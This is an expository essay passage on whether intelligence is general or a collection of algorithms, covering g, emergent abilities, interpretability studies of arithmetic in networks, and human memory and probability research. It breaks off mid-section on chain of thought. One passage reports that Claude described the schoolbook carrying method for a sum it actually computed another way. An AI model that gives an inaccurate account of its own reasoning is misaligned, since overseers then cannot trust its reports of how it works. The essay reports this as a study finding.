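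An experiment would be better evidence than any of these studies. If someone improves one ability and the others follow, the abilities must be connected. Schooling is the closest thing to such an experiment on a large scale. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015) followed people from childhood to old age and linked longer schooling to better scores on particular tests, but not to a higher *g*. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) points out that this result means different things under the two theories. If *g* is a real cause, schooling does not seem to affect it. If *g* emerges from separate abilities, schooling could act only on those abilities, which may then affect one another.

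Mutualism also predicts that the effect on other abilities would be hard to detect. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising the limit on one by a point would raise that ability by about 1.14 points and each of the others by only 0.19. A training study could easily miss an effect that small, even though the same weak links produce correlations of 0.5.

We can't infer from either theory how many algorithms a mind uses. Test scores measure differences between people, so a general algorithm that everyone had and ran equally well would not contribute to those differences. A single cause of the differences also need not be an algorithm. Good nutrition, for example, might improve many separate mechanisms at once. Van der Maas and colleagues warn against inferring a single module for general intelligence from a single general factor.

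### Whether AI fits on the same scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no single scale of intelligence on which AI could rise past animals and then humans, although people often talk as if there were. They define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter did, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. But there are enormous numbers of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them. They write that one formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different answer.

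They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They therefore think it is a mistake to judge an AI's overall ability from one kind of test. A high IQ score may indicate broad ability in humans, because many human abilities go together, but we can't assume they do in a machine. One absurd failure doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans lack it.

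Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills are poorly correlated. This is their weakest support, because the correlations are consistently positive. But their argument about machines doesn't depend on Gardner's view, since a correlation among humans is weak evidence about systems with a different design and training.

Astral Codex Ten defends a looser use of the word "intelligence" by comparing it with strength. We can say that a champion boxer and a champion weightlifter are both stronger than somebody's grandmother, even though we can't say which of the two is stronger, because each would win at some things. Similarly, GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 on both the verbal and the mathematical parts of the SAT. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept such comparisons, because a system that is better at almost everything scores higher overall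 however you weight the tasks. Their objection applies when each side is better at many things, as is now true of people and AI.

A single learning algorithm will produce uneven abilities if its training data cover some subjects better than others, or if it detects patterns that people don't. Uneven abilities are therefore not evidence that a system uses many special methods. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition network name the wrong object by changing a photograph in ways too small for people to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the networks were responding consistently to patterns that people cannot see, and that these patterns also help identify objects in ordinary photographs. This finding contradicts some critics, who had taken the errors as proof that such networks have learned nothing real about objects.

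## The algorithms found inside trained neural networks

Researchers can inspect a trained network much more closely than they can inspect a brain. They can read every weight, switch off any unit and run the same input again to see what changes. This lets them look for the methods a network uses, instead of inferring them from its test scores.

Training a language model starts from random weights. A computer feeds the network some text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a number that is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. The computer then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times with new text. Nothing in this procedure specifies grammar, capital cities or addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*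 that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Most of the networks whose internals researchers have examined are transformers, the usual design for language models. Their attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and other layers, made of units called neurons, process the information at each position.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. Hours on a clock add the same way with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

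You can add hours on a clock by turning the hour hand. At 9 o'clock the hand is 270° clockwise from the top, and five hours turn it another 150°. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which puts the hand at 2 o'clock. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so you never have to subtract 12.

Nanda's group found that the network had learned this method, on dials with 113 positions. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle, which are the coordinates of the tip of the hand. To combine two turns, it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

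cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the hand. The score is 1 if the hand points exactly at the answer and lower otherwise.

The network uses five dials at once because, on a single dial, the right answer scores barely higher than its neighbours, which are only about 3° away and score 0.998. Going from one number to the next moves the hand 14 positions on the first dial and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. On the first dial, an answer that is 8 too high is 8 × 14 = 112 positions from the hand, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998. But on the second, it is nearly opposite the hand and scores −0.99. If the five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one only 1.4.

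The researchers tested their account by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five dials made the network perform much worse. Keeping only the five dials reduced its loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had mostly been noise.

The network also learned in a surprising way. It soon got all its training pairs right while doing badly on the others. Then, after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Because Nanda's group knew the algorithm, they could measure how well the network would do with only the five dials, and how well it would do without them. These measures changed gradually, and they divided the training into three phases:

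1. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the dials.
2. From then until about epoch 9,400, the dials took shape and gradually took over from the memorised answers on the training pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed.
3. Between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded away, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

The change came from weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking the weights. The dials work with smaller weights than the memorised answers require, so weight decay favours the dials. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorised answers to the dials.

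Most of the mechanism was already in place before the test scores jumped at epoch 10,000, though someone who saw only the scores might have said that the ability emerged suddenly then. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and their measures apply only to small networks doing this task.

Networks can also find methods other than rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task.

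Multiplication modulo a prime number looked much messier, because networks seemed to use every possible dial at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been arranging the numbers in an unhelpful order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. In this list, 4 is fourth and 5 is fifth. To multiply 4 by 5, you add their places to get 9, subtract 6 because the list repeats after six numbers, and look up the third number, which is 6. This is correct, since 20 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6. With the numbers in this kind of order, the network turned out to use only a few dials and to multiply numbers by adding their places in the list.

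The network looked disorganised only because people were describing it badly. Researchers' failure to find an algorithm in a network is therefore fairly weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

### Arithmetic in language models

Nanda's network only added numbers, whereas language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and their methods are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. They found that these models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each handle a certain pattern of numbers.

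When the problem is 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to particular patterns of digits. Each has only a small effect, but together they give 158 the highest score.

Nikankin's group examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and matched 91 per cent of them to rules like these. They then switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems that fitted the rule, and by less on other problems. The model still got many of the problems that fitted the rule right, partly because several other rules also applied to them.

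Slightly more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push towards the right answer was weaker. The researchers had expected the model to make mistakes when too few rules applied. They also looked at copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, that its developers had saved during training. The rules had accumulated gradually, and they were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

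Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. Adding up the effects of many rules and choosing the highest score is still an algorithm under the broader definition used here. But unlike Euclid's method, it has no proof that it works for every pair of numbers, and it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The models they studied treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard for them to use the digit-by-digit method that children learn.

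Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their company, Anthropic, had released the year before. Its neurons often have several unrelated functions, so they built a substitute model from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their findings by changing the original model.

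Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the answer from the rough sizes of the two numbers and arrives at something near 92. The other uses only the last digits: Claude has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign of it inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, and learns to do sums in a different way. So asking a model what algorithm it used is not a reliable way to find out.

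The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that did not mention addition, such as a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

The model detected, without being told, that a list of references called for addition. This partly answers Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's comparison with a calculator, which needs a person to decide when to add. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model detects this.

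Lindsey's group also asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the group replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model often activated features for words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". The group got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model was doing.

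Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly method in Llama-3.1-8B. To answer questions such as which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, as it would in any other sum, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, which might suggest that it counts around it.

They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14.

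Much of the computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

These neurons do use dials, but the dials have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. For 18 + 4, the dial with 10 positions shows 2, because the answer ends in 2, and the dial with two positions shows that the answer is even. So at least some of the scattered rules that Nikankin's group found may be part of a more systematic method.

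Knowing the method also helps explain the model's mistakes. When asked which month comes 20 months after October, the model may correctly calculate 30 but fail to convert this into June. In 63 per cent of their tests on month questions that the model got wrong, the researchers found the correct sum inside it.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models all learn to represent numbers with repeating patterns of this kind, though the details depend on their data and training. But a model can represent numbers well without having a general method for adding them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) examined a smaller Llama model after extra training on arithmetic. Its internal state clearly contained the last digit of each number, but hardly any trace of the last digit of their sum. The model also had no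 rule-like way of adding numbers outside the range it had trained on.

### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

When engineers make language models larger and train them for longer, the loss falls smoothly and predictably, but some abilities seem to arrive all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' scores. The paper listed dozens of examples, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

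One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and 540 billion weights.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sudden jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests. If a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). A better model that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will do so about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Its score is more than ten times as high, although its accuracy on single digits has less than doubled.

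The best-known example of a sudden ability fits this explanation well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (2025) gives three models' scores on three-digit addition. The last column below estimates how many single digits they got right. The estimate assumes that every answer has four digits and that errors in different digits are independent, though neither is quite true.

| Weights in the model | Whole answers right | Single digits right (estimate) |
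|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The share of whole answers that are correct jumps between the second model and the third. But the third is 13 times as large as the second, and by this estimate, single-digit accuracy rose more slowly per doubling in size than it had before. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer's group found gradual improvement when they scored models digit by digit. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that testing only a few sizes makes a steep curve look even more like a jump.

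The jump still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for a model that is right 6 per cent of the time, however many single digits it gets right. Havlík similarly notes that the dispute is partly about the mathematics of scoring and partly about which score shows that a model has mastered the task.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that on six of the tasks, small models already gave the right answers higher probabilities while their scores remained close to zero. But they thought scoring could not fully explain the sudden improvements, because these also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose from a few options rather than write a long answer.

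Other researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the scoring. The 2025 survey lists several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, on which models improved sharply even when they could earn partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on multiple-choice questions at many points in training. They measured the probability each model gave to the right option. This probability can change smoothly, but it began to rise only after the training loss fell below a certain level. They therefore suggested defining emergent abilities by a model's loss rather than its size.

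#### The role of chance

Researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers of each size that differed only in their random starting points. The transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the models split into one group that did well on the longer numbers and another that did badly. The share of successful models rose fairly gradually with size. If you trained only one model of each size, you would probably see failure at the small sizes and then a leap to success, though with luck the leap might come much earlier. The two groups remained separate under a continuous score, so this is not the effect that Schaeffer's group described.

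Zhao and colleagues also found that no model succeeded unless it had at least three layers, or at least two attention units in each layer. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a single model of each size would give a misleading estimate of the minimum.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. They used 50 Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a sequence that had started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all 20 models at the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, though on average it came earlier in larger models.

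The ability appeared when some parts of the attention layers learned to attend to the previous token, and others learned to find what had followed the current token the first time it appeared and copy it. To check that this caused the improvement, the researchers took a copy of the model from just before the change and made it use the attention patterns from just after. This alone recovered most of the new ability.

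The mechanism in Nanda's network formed gradually, and then the network's performance improved suddenly. In the Pythia models, the key part of the mechanism itself seems to have formed suddenly, although the saved copies are up to 1,000 training steps apart and could miss gradual changes in between. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes, which appeared in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

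The way researchers score tests explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly, probably including three-digit addition, but not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends repeating such tests with different scoring, questions and prompts, and looking inside the network for a change that comes before the visible jump. The evidence about chance comes mostly from small models, because training hundreds of copies of a large one would cost too much. We therefore know much less about how often a sudden ability depends on luck in the largest models.

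### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

If networks gain at least some of their abilities suddenly, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, such as a country's capital, or a small algorithm. They make three assumptions:

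1. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, with nothing in between.
2. Some quanta are more useful than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. How often each quantum is needed falls off in a regular way, according to a power law.

The third assumption means that a prediction needs the *k*th most useful quantum with a probability proportional to 1/*k*ᵅ⁺¹, where α is a positive number that says how quickly usefulness falls off. Let *a* be the average loss on predictions whose quantum the network has learned, and *b* the higher loss on the others. After the network has learned *n* quanta, its average loss is approximately

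*L*ₙ ≈ *a* + (*b* − *a*)*n*⁻ᵅ / (α ζ(α + 1)).

Here ζ(α + 1) stands for the sum 1 + 1/2ᵅ⁺¹ + 1/3ᵅ⁺¹ + …, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose α is 1. Then 61 per cent of predictions need the first quantum, 15 per cent need the second and 7 per cent need the third, so each quantum learned helps less than the one before. After the network has learned ten quanta, 5.8 per cent of predictions still need one it has not learned, and after a hundred, 0.6 per cent do. By then each step is so small that the curve looks smooth.

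Michaud's group tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to decide whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. The networks learned each task abruptly, and generally learned the common ones first, but their average loss fell smoothly, as the formula predicts.

Language is harder to divide into tasks. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, they found that the models suddenly became able to predict some tokens at a certain size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes. Their quantization model can account for this if most predictions depend on many quanta. Scores would then improve gradually on a test that draws on many different quanta and jump on a test that depends on just one.

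They also tried to identify the quanta in a small language model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off roughly as the theory predicts, with an exponent of −1.24 instead of −1.08, but the method could easily be off by 0.2.

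Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably the first, that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces. A smooth curve could also come from a smooth process. They also ignore that some skills depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the model predicts the effect of a network's size well, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls as training continues.

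For the Pythia models, α is about 0.083. If the model is right and every quantum takes up the same number of weights, halving the part of the loss that a network can still eliminate would require more than 4,000 times as many weights.

Michaud and colleagues compare their quanta with the simple agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Their theory explains how one general training procedure could produce a very large collection of specialized methods, but not how a network chooses among them or combines them.

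### What each view can claim

The algorithms found in these networks support the algorithmic view. Nanda's network adds by a method like turning a hand on five dials, which explains why it gets pairs right that it has never seen. Llama made one of its errors because it calculated 30 but could not convert it into June. Neither explanation involves complexity. But researchers have explained only a few abilities this well, many of them in arithmetic, where answers are easy to check. It's possible that much of what large models do has no description short enough to be useful.

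An emergentist can point out that nobody wrote these algorithms and that no single neuron carries them out. Nanda's network also meets Krakauer and colleagues' test of finding new summary variables inside a network. Its summary variables are the quantities the algorithm works with, the sine and cosine for each of the five dials. When the researchers reduced the activity of the network's 512 neurons to these ten numbers, the loss fell by half.

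Lindsey and colleagues compare language models with living things, because in both cases a simple process has produced intricate mechanisms. This is a better comparison than the one with a vital force, since biologists explain an organism both by how it evolved and by how its parts work. Similarly, knowing how training works explains how a network came to contain an algorithm, but researchers still have to look inside the network to find out which algorithm it is.

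Larger models learned the necessary attention patterns earlier and more reliably, and the smallest networks were too small for some methods. But these results don't establish the threshold view, because some of the smaller Pythia models learned to continue a repeating sequence while others with the same design and number of weights never did.

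## How people get round limits in their reasoning

When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described a method it had not used. People can also be wrong about how they think, but psychologists can test a person's account by predicting from it which problems the person should find hard, and then setting those problems. William Chase and Anders Ericsson of Carnegie Mellon University did this with a student who became extraordinarily good at remembering digits.

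### A memory for running times

Most people who hear random digits, one per second, can repeat about seven of them in order. Psychologists take this number, the digit span, as a sign of how little short-term memory holds. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported that one student raised his span from 7 to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice. The student was Steve Faloon, the paper's third author. Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* describes him as about as typical an undergraduate as the psychologists could have hoped for. He later reached 82, when the highest previously recorded spans were around 20.

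Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, describe the training. For about an hour a day, two to five days a week, an experimenter read digits to Faloon. If he repeated them correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and if not, one digit shorter. After each list he said what he had been thinking. For four days he mostly repeated the digits to himself, and on the fourth he explained at some length that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped to more than 10 digits. Faloon was a very good long-distance runner, and he had started to treat groups of digits as running times.

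The method he eventually developed works roughly like this:

1. Before the list starts, decide how to divide it into groups of three or four digits.
2. Hold each group in mind just long enough to give it a meaning. For example, 3492 is 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to a world record for the mile. If the digits can't be a time, use an age or a year, so that 896 is a very old man of 89.6 and 1943 is near the end of the Second World War.
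3. Link that meaning to the group's place in the plan, while the next group is already arriving.
4. Keep the last few digits in mind by repeating them.
5. To recall the list, go through the plan from the beginning and turn each meaning back into digits.

Faloon's plan for organising the groups was as important as the running times. He found it hard to keep more than three or four groups in order, so after about a month he began to combine groups into "supergroups", and later combined those into larger clusters. Four groups of four digits make 16, and four supergroups of that size make 64, but he never had to keep more than about four things in order at any level. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, also trained a woman who turned digits into dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3.42 p.m. She improved as quickly as Faloon at first, but she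 never developed a plan like his and got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups.

Before Faloon started using ages as well, the psychologists checked that he depended on running times by giving him lists that could not be divided into them. His average span fell by about 20 per cent, and on the first lists of the session he did almost as badly as when he began. He kept the drop from being larger by adapting his method. For example, 564 can't be a time of 5 minutes 64 seconds, so he remembered it as 6:04 and also remembered that he had converted it. A few days later, his average rose from 15.3 digits to 19.5 on lists made up entirely of running times.

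After Faloon had practised for three months, Chase and Ericsson tested him with consonants instead of digits, and his span was only about six. This was long before he could recall 80 digits, but their later paper reports that practice with digits never improved his span for letters. If practice had enlarged his short-term memory, he should have been able to recall more letters too. They estimate that short-term memory reliably holds only three or four items, however much a person practises. Faloon got round this limit by storing the digits in long-term memory. When he recited the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he forgot little except the last group of digits, which he had been repeating to himself.

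Other experts seem to do something similar. Chess masters can reproduce almost a whole position after looking at it for about five seconds, but they do as poorly as everyone else when the pieces are placed at random. In *Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Charness (1994) conclude that people in many fields acquire skills that get round the basic limits of working memory, the small store that we use while thinking.

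### Long multiplication on paper

Faloon's method is useful only to people who know a lot about running, but almost anyone can learn to use pencil and paper. To multiply 347 by 286 in your head by the method taught in schools, you have to remember both numbers while you work out three more, then add those three.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 347 × 6 | 2,082 |
| 347 × 80 | 27,760 |
| 347 × 200 | 69,400 |
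| Total | 99,242 |

The two original numbers and the three intermediate results have 20 digits in total, far more than short-term memory can hold. On paper, you start with 7 × 6 = 42, write down the 2 and carry the 4. Then 4 × 6 = 24, plus the 4 you carried, makes 28, so you write down the 8 and carry the 2. Finally, 3 × 6 = 18, plus 2, makes 20, and the first line reads 2,082. At each step you need only two digits and whatever you carried. The paper stores everything else, and the procedure determines where you look next.

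You also have to know the multiplication table up to 9 × 9 and how to add. With that knowledge, a child with an ordinary memory can multiply two 20-digit numbers, given enough paper and patience.

Long multiplication depends on how we write numbers. It works in columns because moving a digit one place to the left makes it worth ten times as much. In Roman numerals, 347 times 286 is CCCXLVII times CCLXXXVI, and there are no such columns to line up.

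People who calculate in their heads can also hold less in memory by choosing a shorter method. To multiply 47 by 99, for example, you can subtract 47 from 4,700. In *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998) cite many studies that link faster arithmetic to new strategies, which often have fewer intermediate steps.

### Stating chances as counts

If you fed a calculator numbers in a notation it was not built for, it would produce rubbish, but you could not conclude that it was unable to multiply. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that psychologists had made this mistake about people and probability. Many experiments seemed to show that people cannot work out what a medical test result means, and most of them used problems like this one:

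The probability that a forty-year-old woman at a routine screening has breast cancer is 1 per cent. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80 per cent. If she doesn't, it is 9.6 per cent. If her mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

In an earlier study, 95 out of 100 physicians gave an answer between 70 and 80 per cent. The right method, Bayes' theorem, is to divide the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

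(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

So the answer is only 7.8 per cent. The reason is much easier to see if you start with 1,000 women. Ten of them have cancer, and 8 of those ten test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 also test positive. That makes 103 positive tests, of which 8, or 7.8 per cent, are from women with cancer. You don't have to multiply by the 1 per cent, because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is.

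Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student saw every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with counts. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. The students solved 16 per cent of the problems with probabilities and 46 per cent with counts. In shorter versions, which gave only the two numbers they needed, they solved 28 per cent with probabilities and 50 per cent with counts.

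In a second experiment, replacing "the probability is 1 per cent" with "1 per cent of women" made no difference, so mentioning groups of people is not enough. The whole numbers help because they count groups within larger groups, such as the 8 women among the 10.

Later studies confirmed that counts help, though often fewer people succeeded. Hoffrage and colleagues (2015) tested medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021) compared written problems with tree diagrams, which start with all the patients and branch into smaller groups. McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis, which Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) discuss in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*.

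| Study | Correct with probabilities | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage | 16% | 46% |
| Hoffrage and colleagues | 7% | 45% |
| *Natural frequency trees*, text only | 6% | 42% |
| *Natural frequency trees*, diagram only | 22% | 60% |
| McDowell and Jacobs | 4% | 24% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, with visual aids | 26% | 47% |

In the meta-analysis, three-quarters of people still failed to solve the problems when they were given the counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that this was partly because many people turned the counts back into probabilities and then tried to do the harder calculation. They may have been sticking to the kind of method they knew from school.

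Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think our ancestors learned about risks by keeping track of cases, so evolution fitted our minds to counts. Their critics think anything that clearly shows which group is part of which will help, with or without counts. The diagrams with probabilities partly support the critics, since they raised success without counts. Both sides can agree that the right presentation leaves people with less to work out.

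People can also learn to use the probabilities themselves. In one training study that Fenwick and colleagues review, almost nobody could solve such problems at first. After training, people who had learned the formula got about 60 per cent of answers right, and those who had learned to draw the counts got 75 to 90 per cent right. Five weeks later the formula group had fallen to about 20 per cent, while the other group did about as well as before. But when the researchers offered a reward for remembering the formula, people who had learned it stayed at about 70 per cent, and some said they had practised.

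### How far practice carries over

Both kinds of training helped people with new problems of the same type. Learning to use counts on simple problems also helped with harder ones that involved several tests. But practice at one task rarely helps much with a very different one.

Working memory training is one example. In a common version, people keep replacing old items in memory with new ones, for example by judging whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, write that the training carries over more reliably to similar tasks than to very different ones, but they doubt that similarity alone explains the transfer. In one study they cite, practising this kind of matching task improved people's grammar processing more than practising grammar improved their working memory.

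Weak experiments can also make the benefits of training look larger than they are. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) examined chess lessons, music lessons and working memory training, and found smaller benefits in better-designed studies. Their *Cognitive Training* (2022) reports that memory training, music and video games have close to zero benefit for tasks very different from the training when the comparison group also does an engaging activity. Without such a group, an apparent benefit may come from people expecting to improve or enjoying the attention.

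A few studies still find wider benefits. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) reports that six sessions of memory training helped children with exact calculation but not with estimation. The paper suggests that training carries over to tasks that use the same mental processes. This is plausible because exact calculation often requires children to remember intermediate results, but only 29 children had the training.

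These results show the risk of reading too much into a single score. People with a longer memory span tend to do better on intelligence tests, and so to score higher on *g*. But Faloon increased his digit span more than tenfold without even improving his memory for letters.

### A stock of procedures or the ability to find them

One interpretation is that intelligence is simply a large stock of procedures. A second runner reached 68 digits using Faloon's method, which he learned from the psychologists. Nearly everyone who does long multiplication also learned it from someone else. On this view, people can solve so many kinds of problem because others have taught them so many methods. It also explains why training carries over so little, since practising one procedure leaves the others unchanged.

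But somebody had to invent those procedures, so perhaps intelligence is the ability to invent and choose them. Faloon knew just as much about running on the fourth day as on the fifth. What changed was that he saw how to use it. Another volunteer did about as well as he did for the first four days but never found such a method, improved little and quit after a couple of weeks. (Chase and Ericsson describe this person as unmotivated, which may be part of the explanation.)

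One of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants invented a way to solve the probability problems by imagining a beam. In the mammogram problem, the whole beam would represent all the women, and you would cut 1 per cent off one end for those with cancer. You would then keep 80 per cent of the short piece and 9.6 per cent of the long one, to represent the women who test positive. The answer is what remains of the short piece as a share of what remains of both. This is Bayes' theorem, which the participant had never learned.

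The second view better fits the definition of intelligence used here, because that includes solving new problems. A stock of procedures has the same weakness as the calculator with a million functions, which has no way to select the function to use. Weber's participants had an easy method available, but many chose a harder one.

However, people usually need to know other procedures before they can invent a new one. Someone who knew nothing about running could not have come up with Faloon's codes. People also seem to learn how to choose between procedures. Fenwick and colleagues describe theories in which people come to prefer strategies that have worked for them or that they have seen others use. Once a strategy becomes a habit, people are slower to change it when the task changes. So choosing and inventing procedures may both depend on procedures that people have already learned.

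Psychologists know much more about Faloon's method than about how he thought of it. Chase and Ericsson wrote a computer program that predicted with about 90 per cent accuracy how he would code a list of digits. But they built in rules they had worked out from what he told them, so the program did not have to discover that digits could be treated as running times.

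## How AI systems get round limits in their reasoning

Language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, much as people do better at long multiplication on paper. A transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do in sequence before producing the next token, however hard the question is.

### What a transformer cannot do in one go

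Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the third. Someone swaps pairs of cups and then asks where the ball is.

| Positions swapped | Position of the ball afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 |

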